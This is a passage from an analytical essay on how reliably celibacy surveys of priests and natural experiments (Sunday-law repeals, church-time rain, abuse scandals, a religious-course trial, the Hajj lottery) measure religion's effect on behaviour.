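| Involved with men | About 10% | 15% |
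| Minors | 6% attracted to them, though not all acted on it | 6% involved with them |
| Patterns of solitary sexual behavior | 20% | Not listed |

In the 1990 figures, at most 36% of priests were involved with another person. The total reaches half only if it includes priests whose problem was masturbation. The church counts masturbation as a sin against chastity, but people who hear that half of priests are sexually active probably assume that those priests are involved with other people. The news agency may have left out some of Sipe's smaller groups, so the two lists may differ less than they seem to.

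Andrew Greeley, a priest, sociologist and polling expert who had defended the polls on church attendance, attacked Sipe's *A Secret World* in a newspaper review. Berry recalls in *For Richard Sipe, pattern of deceit in celibate culture was his Wittenberg* that Greeley scorned Sipe for drawing conclusions about all priests from priests in therapy. A spokesman for the American bishops made the same objection. The quarrel was also personal. Sipe had used scenes from Greeley's novels to illustrate how priests use women to prove themselves, and Greeley complained to Berry that Sipe had also questioned his celibacy.

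Sipe replied that his critics had misunderstood what kind of study it was. He called it ethnographic and compared it to the anthropologist Margaret Mead's work in Samoa. "This is not a survey. It's not a poll," he told Catholic News Service. In his view, psychotherapy reveals patterns of behavior in enough depth for a researcher to generalize them to priests as a whole.

This defends only part of what Sipe did. Someone who listens to priests for 25 years can learn what kinds of relationships they have and how they hide and excuse them, and priests may tell a therapist things they would never write on a form. But Sipe's sample was unrepresentative, so however well he understood the priests in it, their cases can't establish that half of priests behave in a certain way. The estimate could still be right despite Greeley's objection.

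Other writers have repeated the figure so often that it can seem better supported than it is. For example, Catholic Review reports that the Australian criminologist Stephen de Weger also puts the share at 50%, but he took the number from Sipe. Catholic Review also notes that the figure leaves out religious brothers and sisters, so it doesn't cover nuns.

Other people who know the clergy well disagree about how many priests remain celibate. The psychologist Thomas Plante, who advises on the training of priests, said that far fewer than half of priests are sexually active (Soulsman, 2005, *Question of celibacy revisited*). Timothy Radcliffe, a former head of the Dominican order, said that celibacy had largely broken down in many parts of the world (Catholic News, 2004, *Celibacy Has Largely "Broken down"*). Both may be right, since Plante was talking about the United States.

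Impressions like these may also be too pessimistic. Greeley argues that most priests don't find celibacy a serious problem themselves but believe that most other priests do, because complaints dominate the conversation when priests get together. The Fijian villagers judged each other's church attendance well, but they could see who was in church, whereas priests can rarely see whether other priests are celibate.

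### Accusations of child abuse

Sipe could compare one of his results with outside records. In *Affidavit of A.W. Richard Sipe*, written for a court case, he notes that in 1986 he estimated that 6% of priests become sexually involved with minors. In 2004, researchers at the John Jay College of Criminal Justice published a study, commissioned by the bishops, of accusations in the files of American dioceses and religious orders. Sipe cites its finding that 6.5% of the priests ordained in the period he had studied faced an accusation.

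The study's main figure is lower, with accusations against 4,392 priests, or about 4% of those who served between 1950 and 2002. The two percentages differ because accusations were more common against priests ordained in some decades than in others. In 1993, Greeley had reached a similar figure, 5%, from Chicago records, so the two rivals nearly agreed on the one question that records could help to answer.

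The match is less impressive than Sipe made it sound, because in 1990 he reportedly described the 6% as priests who were attracted to minors, not all of whom had acted on the attraction. Even a perfect estimate of abuse wouldn't show that he was right about relationships between adults, which leave far fewer records.

The John Jay figures count accusations of crimes against children that reached church authorities, so they don't measure celibacy. They miss victims who never came forward, and not every accusation led to a conviction. A priest who has lived with a woman for 20 years has broken his promise of continence but doesn't appear in them. Child abuse is also the same crime whether or not the abuser is free to marry. Sipe told Soulsman that it was a fiction to treat sex with minors as the most common way priests break celibacy.

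### What priests say in anonymous surveys

Greeley preferred to survey a random sample of priests and promise them anonymity. The best-known survey of this kind is a 2002 Los Angeles Times poll, which mailed questionnaires to 5,000 priests in 80 American dioceses. Of these, 1,854 (37%) replied. In one question, priests chose which of four statements came closest to their feelings about the role of celibacy in their lives.

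| Answer | Share in 2002 |
|---|---|
| "Not a problem for me, and I do not waver in my vow" | 34% |
| "Celibacy takes time to achieve, and I consider it an ongoing journey" | About 48% |
| "Celibacy is a discipline I try to follow, but do not always succeed" | About 16% |
| "Celibacy is not relevant to my priesthood, and I do not observe it" | 2% |

The first share comes from Regnerus and colleagues, and the last comes from Crisis Magazine's *Sed Contra A Portrait of Catholic Clergy*. The middle two are approximate, calculated from the average answer that Regnerus and colleagues report, 1.86 on a scale from 1 to 4.

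About 18% of the priests admitted to some failure to keep celibacy. That includes the 2% that Crisis Magazine cites as good news for anyone who worries that celibacy harms priests, and eight times as many who said they did not always succeed in keeping it. The true share may be higher, because the second answer is vague. A priest on "an ongoing journey" could be someone who has abstained from sex for 30 years and finds it hard, or someone who ended an affair last month.

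The third answer is also unclear, because the poll had no question about what the lapses were or how often they happened. A priest who chose it might have a partner or might only masturbate. Regnerus and colleagues say they would not have chosen this wording, but they used it in their own survey in 2020 and 2021 so that they could compare the answers.

By then, between 41% and 45% of priests said they did not waver, depending on which of two mailing lists their names came from. Judging from the average answers, no more than about 13% on either list chose one of the two statements admitting failure. Regnerus and colleagues conclude that priests struggle less with celibacy than they did in 2002. They may be right, but fewer than 10% of the priests they contacted took part, and priests who are breaking their promise have less reason to respond.

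Nonresponse is also a serious problem for the 2002 poll. If all the priests who didn't reply were fully celibate, only about 7% of the 5,000 were not. If none of those who didn't reply were fully celibate, the figure would be 70%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the poll can't show where the true figure lies between them.

Greeley thought people are generally frank about sex when they are sure nobody can identify them. Regnerus and colleagues agree, but add that priests feel embattled after years of abuse scandals and have good reason to hide some things. In their survey, 21% of priests who described themselves as homosexual said they did not always succeed at celibacy, a higher share than in any other group. The higher share may partly reflect honesty, since priests willing to disclose an orientation that the church treats as a bar to ordination may also be more willing to disclose a lapse.

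In both surveys, politically conservative priests reported a stronger commitment to celibacy. Regnerus and colleagues add that priests who disagree with the church's sexual teaching tend not to follow it themselves. Lay Catholics show a similar pattern with contraception, and in both groups it isn't clear whether the disagreement or the behavior comes first.

A survey with a much better response rate asked priests what they think and want, not what they do. Dean Hoge and Jacqueline Wenger of the Catholic University of America wrote to 1,200 randomly chosen diocesan priests and 600 members of religious orders, and about 70% of each group replied, according to Beliefnet's *Survey Suggests Gay Priest Culture* (2002). People may be more willing to answer a questionnaire that doesn't ask them to admit breaking their vows. The Los Angeles Times' *Gay Subset Exists in Church, Poll Finds* reports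 that 56% thought diocesan priests should be free to marry, but only 12% said they would probably marry if they could.

### Poland and Malta

Józef Baniak, a Polish sociologist, surveyed over 800 priests. According to the 2009 BBC report *Polish Church under growing pressure*, more than half of them (53.7%) wanted to marry and have a family. A smaller group, 12%, reported a stable relationship with a woman, and over 30% reported having had a sexual relationship with one at some time in their lives.

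An estimate that half of priests are continent at any one time could mean that half have always been continent and half never have, or that nearly all are continent for about half their careers. It doesn't show how many have ever broken the promise. In Baniak's survey, that number was far higher than the number who were in a stable relationship when he asked.

*Meet Father and ... Mrs.?* (2009), an article on GetReligion, an American website about religion in the news, criticized a British journalist for drawing too broad a conclusion from the survey. Priests who agree to discuss their love lives with a sociologist may not be typical. But they had little reason to claim a girlfriend they didn't have, so unless the sample was badly skewed, 12% is probably too low for the share with a partner. The figure also excludes casual relationships and relationships with men.

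In Malta, where more than 80% of people are Catholic, Andrea Catania surveyed 149 people and interviewed eight priests from different orders. She began by assuming that a man without a partner must be lonely, and was puzzled that most of the priests she knew seemed happy. The study was timely because Malta's archbishop, Charles Scicluna, had said in 2024 that celibacy should become optional for priests.

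Catania concludes that celibacy contributes to priests' loneliness, but that a lack of close friends, stereotypes about priests, and time spent in the priesthood may contribute too. The priests described loneliness in complicated ways that did not depend on how they practiced celibacy. Some, but not all, wanted to marry. Catania also writes that celibacy affected the lives of priests who had integrated it well differently from the lives of those who had not.

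Eight interviews can't show how common any of this is. Survey respondents said whether all the priests they knew practiced celibacy, which is a less threatening question than one about their own conduct. But their answers can't be turned into a rate, because ten people may all be thinking of the same priest.

Catania notes that diocesan priests tend to live alone, while members of religious orders live in communities. If loneliness were the main reason for lapses, priests in religious orders should find celibacy easier. But in both American surveys that Regnerus and colleagues analyzed, priests in religious orders reported about the same commitment to celibacy as diocesan priests. This doesn't rule out loneliness as the main reason, since priests who live in communities can also be lonely.

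### Leaving to marry

A priest who falls in love can also resign. Few did until the 1960s, but many left after the Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's bishops from 1962 to 1965 that changed much of Catholic life. The Jesuit journal *La Civiltà Cattolica* reported in 2007 that 69,063 priests had left the ministry between 1964 and 2004, and that 11,213 had later returned. The number who left equals roughly a sixth of the approximately 420,000 priests in 1970, but a smaller share of all the men who were priests during those 40 years, because many more were ordained after 1970.

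Sipe was one of those who left. He was ordained in 1959, and the Vatican released him from his vows in 1970. He then married in the Catholic Church and remained a member in good standing. He gave up a lifelong commitment, but it would be misleading to count that as the same kind of failure as breaking it in secret.

Estimates of how many priests leave to marry vary. *50% of Departing Priests Cite Woman or Celibacy* (Los Angeles Times, 2003) summarizes Hoge's research on men who leave. Between 20% and 30% had fallen in love with a woman, and another 20% to 30% felt lonely and unappreciated and could no longer accept celibacy. Between 5% and 15% wanted an open, long-term relationship with a man. A headline published by Instituto Humanitas Unisinos (2013) put the share of all Brazilian priests who leave to marry at one in four. That figure is very high and would need better evidence than a headline.

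Greeley argues that celibacy alone rarely makes priests leave. He found that those who leave also dislike the work so much that they wouldn't choose it again, while many priests who would like to marry stay because they enjoy being priests more than they expect to enjoy marriage. This is consistent with Hoge's findings, because priests may fall in love whether they love or hate their parish, but those who hate it will find it much easier to resign.

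Few current priests say they plan to leave. Greeley (2004), in *For Priests, Celibacy Is Not the Problem*, reports that 93% of the priests in the 2002 Los Angeles Times poll would choose the priesthood again and only 2% said they would probably leave. In a telephone poll, also in 2002, 10% had seriously considered leaving in the past five years (National Catholic Reporter, 2002). Greeley uses such figures to argue that celibacy doesn't make priests miserable. They are good evidence for that, but not that priests abstain from sex, because a priest with a discreet partner might also be very satisfied with his job.

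Resignations also affect the surveys. If priests who can't live without a partner tend to leave, those who remain will be more likely on average to abstain from sex. In the same way, the smoking rate among active Latter-day Saints falls when smokers stop going to church.

### Work, property and length of life

Other effects of the vows are much easier to see. Nearly all priests, monks and nuns stay unmarried, and most have no children, although some priests have secretly become fathers. Monks and nuns in many orders get up, pray, eat and work at set times every day for decades. Diocesan priests have more freedom, but in the 2002 telephone poll, 40% said they worked more than 60 hours a week, and 20% said more than 80.

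The vow of poverty has changed the lives of monks and nuns less than its name suggests. Members of an order share its property, so a monk may own almost nothing and still live comfortably. At the 1990 meeting that Motta describes, Luise Ahrens, the head of the Maryknoll Sisters, told the superiors that members of religious orders had followed other American Catholics "up the socioeconomic ladder". She thought they should remember that their vow called them to see life from the position of the poor. Even so, a nun who gives her professional salary to her community makes a large and verifiable financial sacrifice.

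The daily life of a monastery may affect how long people live. In a 2003 study, the demographer Marc Luy used the records of more than 11,000 monks and nuns in Bavaria from 1890 to 1995 to investigate why women live longer than men. Monks and nuns were useful for this because they live in such similar ways. In the general population, the gap in life expectancy between men and women grew to several years after the Second World War. Among monks and nuns it stayed at about one year, mainly because monks lived longer than other men. Nuns lived about as long as other women.

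The monks' longer lives seem more likely to come from less dangerous work, fewer risks and regular habits than from religious orders choosing healthy applicants. Selection could explain some of the advantage, but the orders also chose healthy women, and nuns did not outlive other women by nearly as much. The monks' advantage is large, and nobody can exaggerate their lifespan in a survey, but it doesn't show whether the monks kept their vow of chastity.

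### Buddhist monks in Thailand

Monks in other religions also give up sex. In Theravada Buddhism, the main religion of Thailand, a fully ordained monk follows 227 rules. If he has sexual intercourse, he stops being a monk at once and can't be ordained again. He is also not supposed to accept or handle money, although many Thai monks do.

Unlike a Catholic priest, a Thai monk can leave whenever he likes without disgrace, and many men are ordained for only a few weeks or months. This should make secret relationships less common, because a monk who wants a girlfriend can give back his robes first. But the abbot of an important temple has status, a title and often control of a lot of money, so he would lose much more by leaving than a young man ordained for the summer.

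In July 2025, Thai police arrested a woman and said she had had sexual relationships with at least nine monks, several of them abbots, and had blackmailed some of them with photographs and videos. Police said she had received about 385 million baht, or roughly $12 million, over three years. The monks left the monkhood or were expelled. Any monk who paid her must also have had access to a great deal of money, so the case suggests that he had stopped following more than one rule.

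The scandal shows that some senior monks broke one of the most serious rules in their religion and stayed in their posts, but not how many did. Thailand has well over 200,000 monks, and a police investigation exposed these nine, just as many of Sipe's priests came to his attention because they were in trouble.

### How many priests are continent?

The answer depends on what counts as a lapse. If a priest is continent as long as he has no current sexual partner, Sipe's estimate of about half is a reasonable lower limit for the United States, because his methods probably overrepresented sexually active priests. The Polish survey gives a rough upper limit of 88%, because 12% of priests admitted to a stable relationship with a woman. The true figure is lower if any of the others had casual partners, had relationships with men or didn't tell the truth. The share of continent priests could therefore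 be anywhere from about half to somewhat under nine tenths, though these limits come from different countries and decades. There is no comparable estimate for nuns.

The share who keep their vows is lower by the church's standard, which also forbids masturbation. Only about a third of the American priests who replied to a 2002 survey said they never wavered.

Even if only half of priests are abstaining from sex at any one time, they differ greatly from other men of working age, most of whom are sexually active. The difference is far larger than any researchers have found between teenagers who take abstinence pledges and similar teenagers who don't. But a man who has little interest in sex or marriage gives up less by becoming a priest, and nobody knows how many of the abstinent priests would have lived much the same way without the promise.

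## Does religion cause the difference, or attract people who already behave that way?

Religion may attract people who already behave differently, and this selection could explain much of the difference between religious people and others, not only among priests. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing people at random to be reminded of God, but the reminders last only minutes. Studies that compare teenagers who took virginity pledges with similar teenagers who didn't can correct only for traits that researchers have measured.

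Suppose 10% of a town's churchgoers drink heavily, compared with 30% of its other adults. This could be because church keeps people from drinking heavily, or because heavy drinkers avoid church. To separate the two explanations, economists have looked for natural experiments, which are outside events that change some people's religious practice almost at random.

Then a flood destroys the bridge to Norton's church, and 100 typical churchgoers stop going. If the difference exists only because heavy drinkers avoid church, these 100 people will drink as they did before, and Norton will still have 220 heavy drinkers. If churchgoing causes the whole difference, 30 of them will drink heavily instead of 10, the same rate as among people who never went, and Norton will have 240. Suppose researchers count 230 in Norton and still 220 in Selby. Ten more people drink heavily because 100 stopped going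 to church, an effect of 10 percentage points. Churchgoing then explains half of the original 20-point difference, and selection explains the rest.

The researchers compare the two towns as a whole, rather than churchgoers with non-churchgoers. The people who still attend church after the flood may be the most devout, so comparing them with everyone else would reintroduce selection bias.

The calculation works only if drinking in the two towns would have changed by the same amount without the flood. Researchers can partly check this by seeing whether the towns followed the same trend in earlier years. The flood must also affect drinking only by keeping people from church. If the bridge also led to the liquor store, or if people drank more because the flood had ruined their homes, the answer would be wrong. Data can't fully rule out such other effects, so most disputes about natural experiments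 are about them. The result also applies only to people who stopped going to church because of the bridge, so it doesn't show how the 300 who found another way there would behave if they stopped going.

### When shops opened on Sundays

Many American states once had "blue laws" that banned most shopping on Sundays. In *The Church vs. the Mall*, Gruber and Hungerman (2006) studied 16 states that repealed these laws between 1955 and 1991. Repeal gave churchgoers something else to do on Sundays.

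States seem to have repealed their restrictions on Sunday sales for a mixture of reasons, not simply because religion was already weakening. Some states acted after court rulings, others after lobbying by shops. Opponents often won in court because the exceptions made little sense. Arkansas, for example, let shops sell film and flashbulbs on Sundays but not cameras.

Gruber and Hungerman used the General Social Survey to compare the change in attendance after repeal with the change over the same years in states whose laws stayed the same. Attendance fell by about 5% on average after repeal. The share of people who went every week fell by 3.5 percentage points, or 15%, but the share who never went did not rise. People apparently went less often without giving up church altogether.

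Giving to religious organizations fell by $109 a year per household, about a quarter of the average. This estimate relies on only three states, and the fall could be due to chance once the researchers allow for similarities among people in the same state. Records from four large Protestant denominations, which cover many more repeals, show that church spending per member fell by about 6%.

To study drinking and drug use, Gruber and Hungerman used a survey that had followed thousands of young people since 1979. Interviewers asked about church attendance that year, before several of the states repealed their laws, so the researchers knew who had attended beforehand. They counted people as heavy drinkers if they had drunk six or more drinks in one sitting in the past month. Over the years of the survey, 31.5% of those who had attended church in 1979 were heavy drinkers, compared with 40.3% of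 those who had not. After repeal, heavy drinking among the attenders rose by 5.5 percentage points relative to non-attenders in the same state and year, which closed at least half of the gap.

The researchers tested several other explanations. Attendance did not drop in the two years before repeal, as it should have if religion had already been declining. Membership in sports clubs, hobby clubs and other secular groups held steady, and donations to nonreligious causes rose, so people were not withdrawing from community life in general. Young people's working hours did not change either. Open shops, the most obvious rival explanation, should not have narrowed the gap on their own, because they gave attenders and non-attenders the same new ways to spend Sunday, some of which involved drinking.

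This is a good answer, but the effect seems too large for the change in attendance. A 3.5-point drop in weekly attendance can hardly explain a 5.5-point rise in heavy drinking unless young people cut back on church much more than other adults did, or many people who cut back only a little began drinking heavily. The drug results are even harder to believe, because marijuana use among attenders rose by 10.7 points relative to non-attenders, although the gap was only about 9 points.

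Heavy drinking in the whole sample rose by 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. Attenders made up about 80% of the sample, so if both estimates are right, drinking rose by less than 3 points among attenders and fell by about 3 points among non-attenders. Non-attenders have no obvious reason to drink less because of Sunday shopping, so some of the narrowing between the groups may be unrelated to church.

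The drinking figures are also self-reported. A young man who thinks of himself as a churchgoer may understate his drinking, and become more candid once he attends less often. The gap in reported drinking would then narrow even if nobody drank more.

*Does church attendance cause people to vote?* used the same repeals to study elections. Attendance again fell by 5%, and voter turnout fell by about one percentage point. Elections are held on Tuesdays, so new Sunday leisure is a less convincing explanation for the change in turnout than for the change in drinking.

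### Rain at church time

Rain also keeps people from church, and people don't choose when it rains. In *Sinning in the Rain*, Moreno-Medina (2023) used rainfall to study whether church attendance affected crime in the United States between 1980 and 2016. Most American services take place between 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. on Sunday, and attendance is 17% lower when it rains during those hours, according to his university's account (UTSA, 2022). He compared hourly rainfall with crime in 1,361 counties, according to Christianity Today's *Duke University Study Finds More Sin in the Rain* (2021).

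*Church attendance and crime (2021)*, an economics blog post, quotes Moreno-Medina's main estimates. One more Sunday with rain at church time raised a county's drug, alcohol and white-collar crime for the year by around 0.25%. White-collar crime includes fraud and forgery. He found no effect on violent crime, such as murder and robbery, or on property crime.

The calculation resembles the one for Norton. A wet Sunday is one of 52 in the year, so a 17% drop in attendance that day lowers the year's attendance by about 0.33%. If that raises crime by 0.25%, each 1% fall in attendance raises crime by about 0.75%. Moreno-Medina's own estimates of this increase, which use more detailed data, are 0.8% for drug crime and about two thirds of a percent for alcohol-related and white-collar crime.

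Rain might affect crime in ways unrelated to church, so he adjusted for rain at other times, which should matter just as much if wet weather itself leads people to break the law. The effect also came mainly from more religious counties, where rain would keep more people home from church.

Moreno-Medina also used time diaries and found that when it rained at church time, people spent more time on leisure at home but were no more likely to go to restaurants, to the mall or outdoors. Church may therefore just occupy people for a morning, when some would otherwise drink at home, rather than improve them. But it is harder to see how a free Sunday morning would lead to embezzlement, and white-collar crime rose only after a delay.

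The crime figures are arrest rates, according to Religion News Service's *Sinning in the rain* (2021), so they don't rely on people reporting their own behavior. They depend partly on the police, but rain on a Sunday is unlikely to make officers investigate more fraud.

The change in crime is surprisingly large for such a small change in attendance, perhaps partly because of who stays home. Moreno-Medina found that the people rain keeps from church are more likely than others to be young, male and educated beyond high school. Young men commit a large share of drug offenses, so church may affect their behavior more than that of a retired couple who attend in any weather. The estimate therefore can't show how much crime would rise if everyone stopped going to church.

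Missing one service is unlikely to change what anyone believes about God, so the result, if right, is evidence that attending affects behavior even when belief stays the same. The effect could come from the company of other members or from a weekly reminder of religious teaching. UTSA notes that Moreno-Medina had not yet established which.

The contrast between kinds of crime fits the older research that Baier and Wright reviewed. Churchgoers may drink more in a week when they miss church, but most people don't commit robbery whether or not they attend.

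### After a local scandal

The abuse scandals in the Catholic Church drove some people away for years. In *Losing my religion*, Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2015) collected data on 3,024 scandals between 1980 and 2010, including the address of each parish or other institution involved and the date a newspaper first reported the accusation. They compared neighborhoods, defined by postal code, before and after a scandal.

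Comparing neighborhoods with and without scandals shows the effect of a scandal only if its date had nothing to do with how the neighborhood was already changing. This is plausible, because most accusations became public decades after the alleged abuse, and a *Boston Globe* story in January 2002 set off many others across the country. The two groups of neighborhoods also followed similar trends before the scandals.

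After a scandal, the number of Catholic schools in the neighborhood fell by about 5%, and the number of people working for churches of all kinds fell by 3%. Many Catholics who left joined another denomination at first, but after the first few years most of those affected had no religious affiliation. The table shows the changes among people who grew up Catholic, four or more years after a scandal, with margins of error calculated from the published results.

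| Survey answer | Change in percentage points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Is Catholic | -10.4 | -20 to 0 |
| Attends services more than once a month | -12.2 | -21 to -3 |
| Prays every day | -6.2 | -16 to 3 |
| Believes in God | +0.6 | -13 to 14 |
| Believes in an afterlife | +1.2 | -8 to 10 |

Attendance clearly fell, while belief seems to have stayed much the same. Bottan and Perez-Truglia conclude that belief fell by less than attendance, if at all. Their evidence is better for belief in the afterlife than for belief in God, where the margin of error is too wide to rule out a large fall. Still, the results fit the idea that people keep the beliefs they learned as children long after they stop going to church.

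Charitable donations in the affected neighborhoods also fell, by 1.3% in the long term. This figure comes from tax returns, on which people must declare their donations to claim a deduction, so it is harder to inflate than survey answers. Some of this money would have paid for worship, so the researchers also checked the tax filings of Catholic charities that provide social services, excluding parishes and schools. Donations to these charities fell by 12.9%, though this estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Jobs in local social services, such as soup kitchens and homeless shelters, fell by 3.6%.

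After scandals, giving fell by 0.43% for every 1% fall in religious participation. Simple comparisons between neighborhoods with more and less participation give almost the same figure, 0.38%. If the scandals reduced giving only by reducing participation, little of the usual link between participation and giving comes from religion attracting people who already give more.

But a scandal could also reduce giving by causing general disgust, or by making people avoid anything with "Catholic" in its name. Bottan and Perez-Truglia argue against general disgust by pointing out that people did not become measurably less trusting, and that they voted and returned census forms as often as before. This is only a partial answer, because people can be angry with Church leaders and still do these things.

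They have a better reply to the objection about the Catholic name. In the first three years, many of the Catholics who had left were trying other churches. Donations to Catholic charities fell during that time, but total giving did not. These people seem to have found other causes to support, and to have given less only after they left organized religion. This suggests that belonging to a congregation of any denomination kept them giving. However, the early fall in donations to Catholic charities was small enough to be due to chance, so this evidence is weak.

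Bottan and Perez-Truglia think congregations raise giving mainly because they ask for money, put some pressure on members to contribute, and tell them about good causes. They cite a field experiment in which donations rose by 75% when Salvation Army collectors approached people directly. If they are right, someone who leaves a parish may care about the poor as much as before but give less because they are asked less often.

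The scandals and the Sunday laws gave different results for voting. If attendance had affected turnout as strongly after the scandals as it seemed to after the repeals, turnout should have fallen by about 1.8%, but Bottan and Perez-Truglia could rule out a fall that large. Perhaps Catholic parishes do less than Protestant churches to get members to vote. People who leave in anger may also stay more active in public life than those who stop attending because they can shop on Sundays. Attendance may therefore not affect everyone in the same way.

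### A religious course assigned at random

Researchers can rarely assign religion to people at random, but Bryan, Choi and Karlan (2018) came close in *Randomizing Religion*. They worked in the Philippines with International Care Ministries, an evangelical Protestant charity that runs a course for very poor households. Its 15 weekly meetings normally cover Christian teaching, health, and small-business skills.

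Each of 160 pastors chose two communities where they did not already work. The researchers then randomly assigned the 320 communities to the full course, the course without its religious part, the religious part alone, or nothing. This let them separate the effect of the religious teaching from that of the practical lessons. About six months after the course ended, interviewers from an independent organization visited the households. They did not mention the charity, and they asked about income before the main questions on religion. The analysis covered 6,276 households.

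Households invited to the religious part scored slightly higher on three measures of religiosity, by 0.08 to 0.13 standard deviations, but people may have given the answers they thought a good Christian should give. The researchers tried to avoid this problem with a method that hides each person's answer. Interviewers read out a list of statements and asked only how many were true. For half the people, chosen at random, the list included an extra statement, such as having read or listened to the Bible in the past week. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share of people for whom the extra statement is true. The course also seemed to raise religiosity when measured this way, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

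Reported household income was 9.2% higher, about $8.60 a month. But adults worked no more hours in total, and household spending, food security and life satisfaction did not change significantly. People rated themselves slightly lower compared with others in their community.

Income rose without any sign of it in spending or food, which is odd. The extra money may have been too little to show up in the survey's sample of purchases, or the households may have saved it, as the course encouraged. The income figure may also be partly an error. When the researchers compared the religious part of the course alone with no course at all, the rise was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

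Bryan and colleagues suggest that the religious teaching made people persevere more, since those invited to it agreed slightly more often with statements such as "I finish whatever I begin". The practical lessons also brought people together every week but had no significant effect on income at six months, so company alone probably doesn't explain the result. But the religious lessons taught people to treat work as a sacred ministry and to stop wasting money on gambling and drink. A secular course that taught hard work and thrift with equal conviction might have had the same effect.

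People invited to the religious part also reported better hygiene, such as keeping animals in a sanitary way. When the researchers used the hidden-answer method to ask about washing hands and treating water, they found no significant improvement. Both results can be right, since they cover different habits, but people could also have learned what to say.

A simple survey would have suggested the opposite effect on income. Among households not offered the religious teaching, the more religious people worked fewer hours and earned less. This is more likely because poorer people are drawn to religion, perhaps for the help congregations give their members, than because religion makes people poorer. Selection can therefore hide an effect of religion as well as create the appearance of one.

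By thirty months after the course, the difference in how religious people were had disappeared, but those invited to the religious part were 3.6 percentage points less likely to call themselves Catholic and 2.3 points more likely to call themselves Protestant. The evidence on income and spending was mixed by then, and the researchers found no significant effects when they combined all their comparisons.

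The course and the scandals help to separate the effects of attending from those of believing because they changed different things. The scandals reduced attendance but left belief roughly unchanged, and giving fell. The course strengthened people's stated faith, but they attended only about one more service a year, on top of an average of nearly 40, and that increase could be due to chance. The better-supported change in conduct, the fall in giving, therefore followed a change in attendance. However, almost everyone in the Philippine study was already religious, so the course could only make believers somewhat more fervent, and the study can't show what would happen if an atheist came to believe in God.

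### Winning a place on the pilgrimage to Mecca

Every Muslim who can afford it has a duty to make the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, once in a lifetime. Saudi Arabia limits the number of visas, and Pakistan allocates many of its visas by lottery. In *Estimating the Impact of the Hajj*, Clingingsmith, Khwaja and Kremer (2009) interviewed 1,605 applicants for the 2006 pilgrimage five to eight months after it took place.

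About 99% of the winners went on the pilgrimage, but so did 11% of the losers, who found a place through a private tour operator or a special quota. Those losers may have been richer or more determined than the rest, so the researchers compared all winners with all losers, whether or not they had gone. They then divided the difference by 0.88, because winning raised the chance of going by 88 percentage points. If a habit were 8.8 points more common among winners, the estimated effect of the pilgrimage would be 10 points.

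The Hajj made people 26% more likely to pray regularly in a mosque and nearly doubled the share who regularly fasted outside Ramadan, to about 9%. Pilgrims also became less attached to customs common in South Asia but not in Islam generally, such as wearing amulets.

The pilgrims' opinions also changed. They were 22% more likely to say that people of different religions are equal, and more likely to support education and professional work for women. They were 17% more likely to say that it is never right to physically punish someone who has dishonored the family. The researchers found no increase in support for a political role for religion or in hostility to the West.

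Because a lottery picked the winners, selection can't explain these differences unless it affected who gave interviews. The interviewers did reach a larger share of winners (66.5%) than losers (60%), but the results held in areas where the two rates were nearly equal.

A bigger problem is that the study relies on what pilgrims say about themselves. Returning pilgrims may use the title Hajji, and a man with that title may feel he ought to say that he prays and wants peace. Even if every answer is true, the results cover religious practice and opinions, not everyday behavior. A man who says he would never beat a relative over the family's honor may never have faced that choice. Clingingsmith and colleagues say that more work is needed to learn how the Hajj affects what pilgrims do.

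The researchers think the pilgrims became more tolerant mainly because they met Muslims from around the world. Pilgrims didn't gain more formal knowledge of Islam, and some tolerant attitudes tended to increase more among those who traveled in small groups and so probably met more strangers. Pilgrims' views improved most toward Indonesians, the foreign pilgrims they saw most often apart from Saudis. A long stay among strangers from a hundred countries might make people more tolerant even without prayer. But most of these pilgrims wouldn't have taken such a trip without their religion, since the median applicant had saved for more than four years to pay for it.

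### Following the same people over time

Lotteries and floods are rare, so most researchers rely on surveys that question the same people repeatedly. Aksoy and Wiertz (2024) used two large British surveys, with about 26,000 and 80,000 people, covering 1991 to 2021. They tested whether people who began to attend services more often later became more trusting and helpful than they had been before. Comparing people with their earlier selves removes the effect of anything that stays the same, such as a generous temperament, but not the effect of things that change. For instance, a woman who has a baby may start going to church and volunteering at a playgroup in the same year for reasons unrelated to faith.

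Attendance had a positive effect on average, and other measures of religiosity had weaker effects. This again suggests that what people do together matters more than what they believe, at least for helping and trust. But the benefits appeared mostly among Anglicans and other Protestants. They were weaker and mostly not significant among Catholics and Hindus, and among Muslims attendance had a negative effect on one outcome, perceived cooperativeness. Such large differences between religious groups are hard to explain if belief in a watchful God is the main cause.

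Joseph Bulbulia and colleagues followed 33,198 New Zealanders from 2018 to 2021. They estimated how much people would give and volunteer if everyone attended services at least four times a month, if nobody attended, and if attendance stayed as it was (Dolan, 2025, *Scientists use cutting-edge analysis to determine whether church attendance really boosts charitable acts*).

The method combines a prediction of how likely each person is to attend religious services, based on everything the survey recorded about them, with a prediction of how much they would give if they attended and if they didn't. The result can be right even if one of the two predictions is wrong, which makes the method more reliable than an ordinary adjustment. But if something the survey never measured leads people both to attend and to give, neither prediction will account for it. The researchers calculated how strong such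 an influence would have to be to change their conclusions, but no calculation can rule one out.

Bulbulia and colleagues found that if everyone regularly attended religious services, both donations and volunteering would increase. The effects were modest for each person, but across the country they would add about 2.4 billion New Zealand dollars a year in donations, equal to roughly 4% of the government's budget. If nobody attended, volunteering would fall slightly, but there was no reliable evidence that donations would fall. Bulbulia attributes the small change to how few New Zealanders attend now.

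The estimate for universal attendance involves a good deal of guesswork. It includes convinced atheists, hardly any of whom go to church four times a month, so the researchers had to predict how they would behave if they did, mostly from the behavior of other people. An atheist persuaded to attend might resent going and give nothing.

Simpler methods gave larger effects than this analysis did, and Bulbulia said the size of the exaggeration surprised him. This suggests that selection explains part of the usual link between churchgoing and charity in New Zealand. Bottan and Perez-Truglia's results suggest that selection matters much less among American Catholics, but only if the scandals reduced giving solely by reducing churchgoing.

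All the New Zealand figures for giving and volunteering are self-reported. Because people have less reason to invent help they received than help they gave, the researchers also asked whether participants had received help in the past week. Regular attendance made people more likely to receive both time and money from friends and the wider community, but had no reliable effect on help from family. However, receiving more help doesn't show that a person has become more helpful, since they may only have joined a helpful congregation.

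Religious institutions make up about 40% of New Zealand's charitable sector, so much of the extra money might go to the churches themselves.

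## Why does religion govern some conduct and not other conduct?

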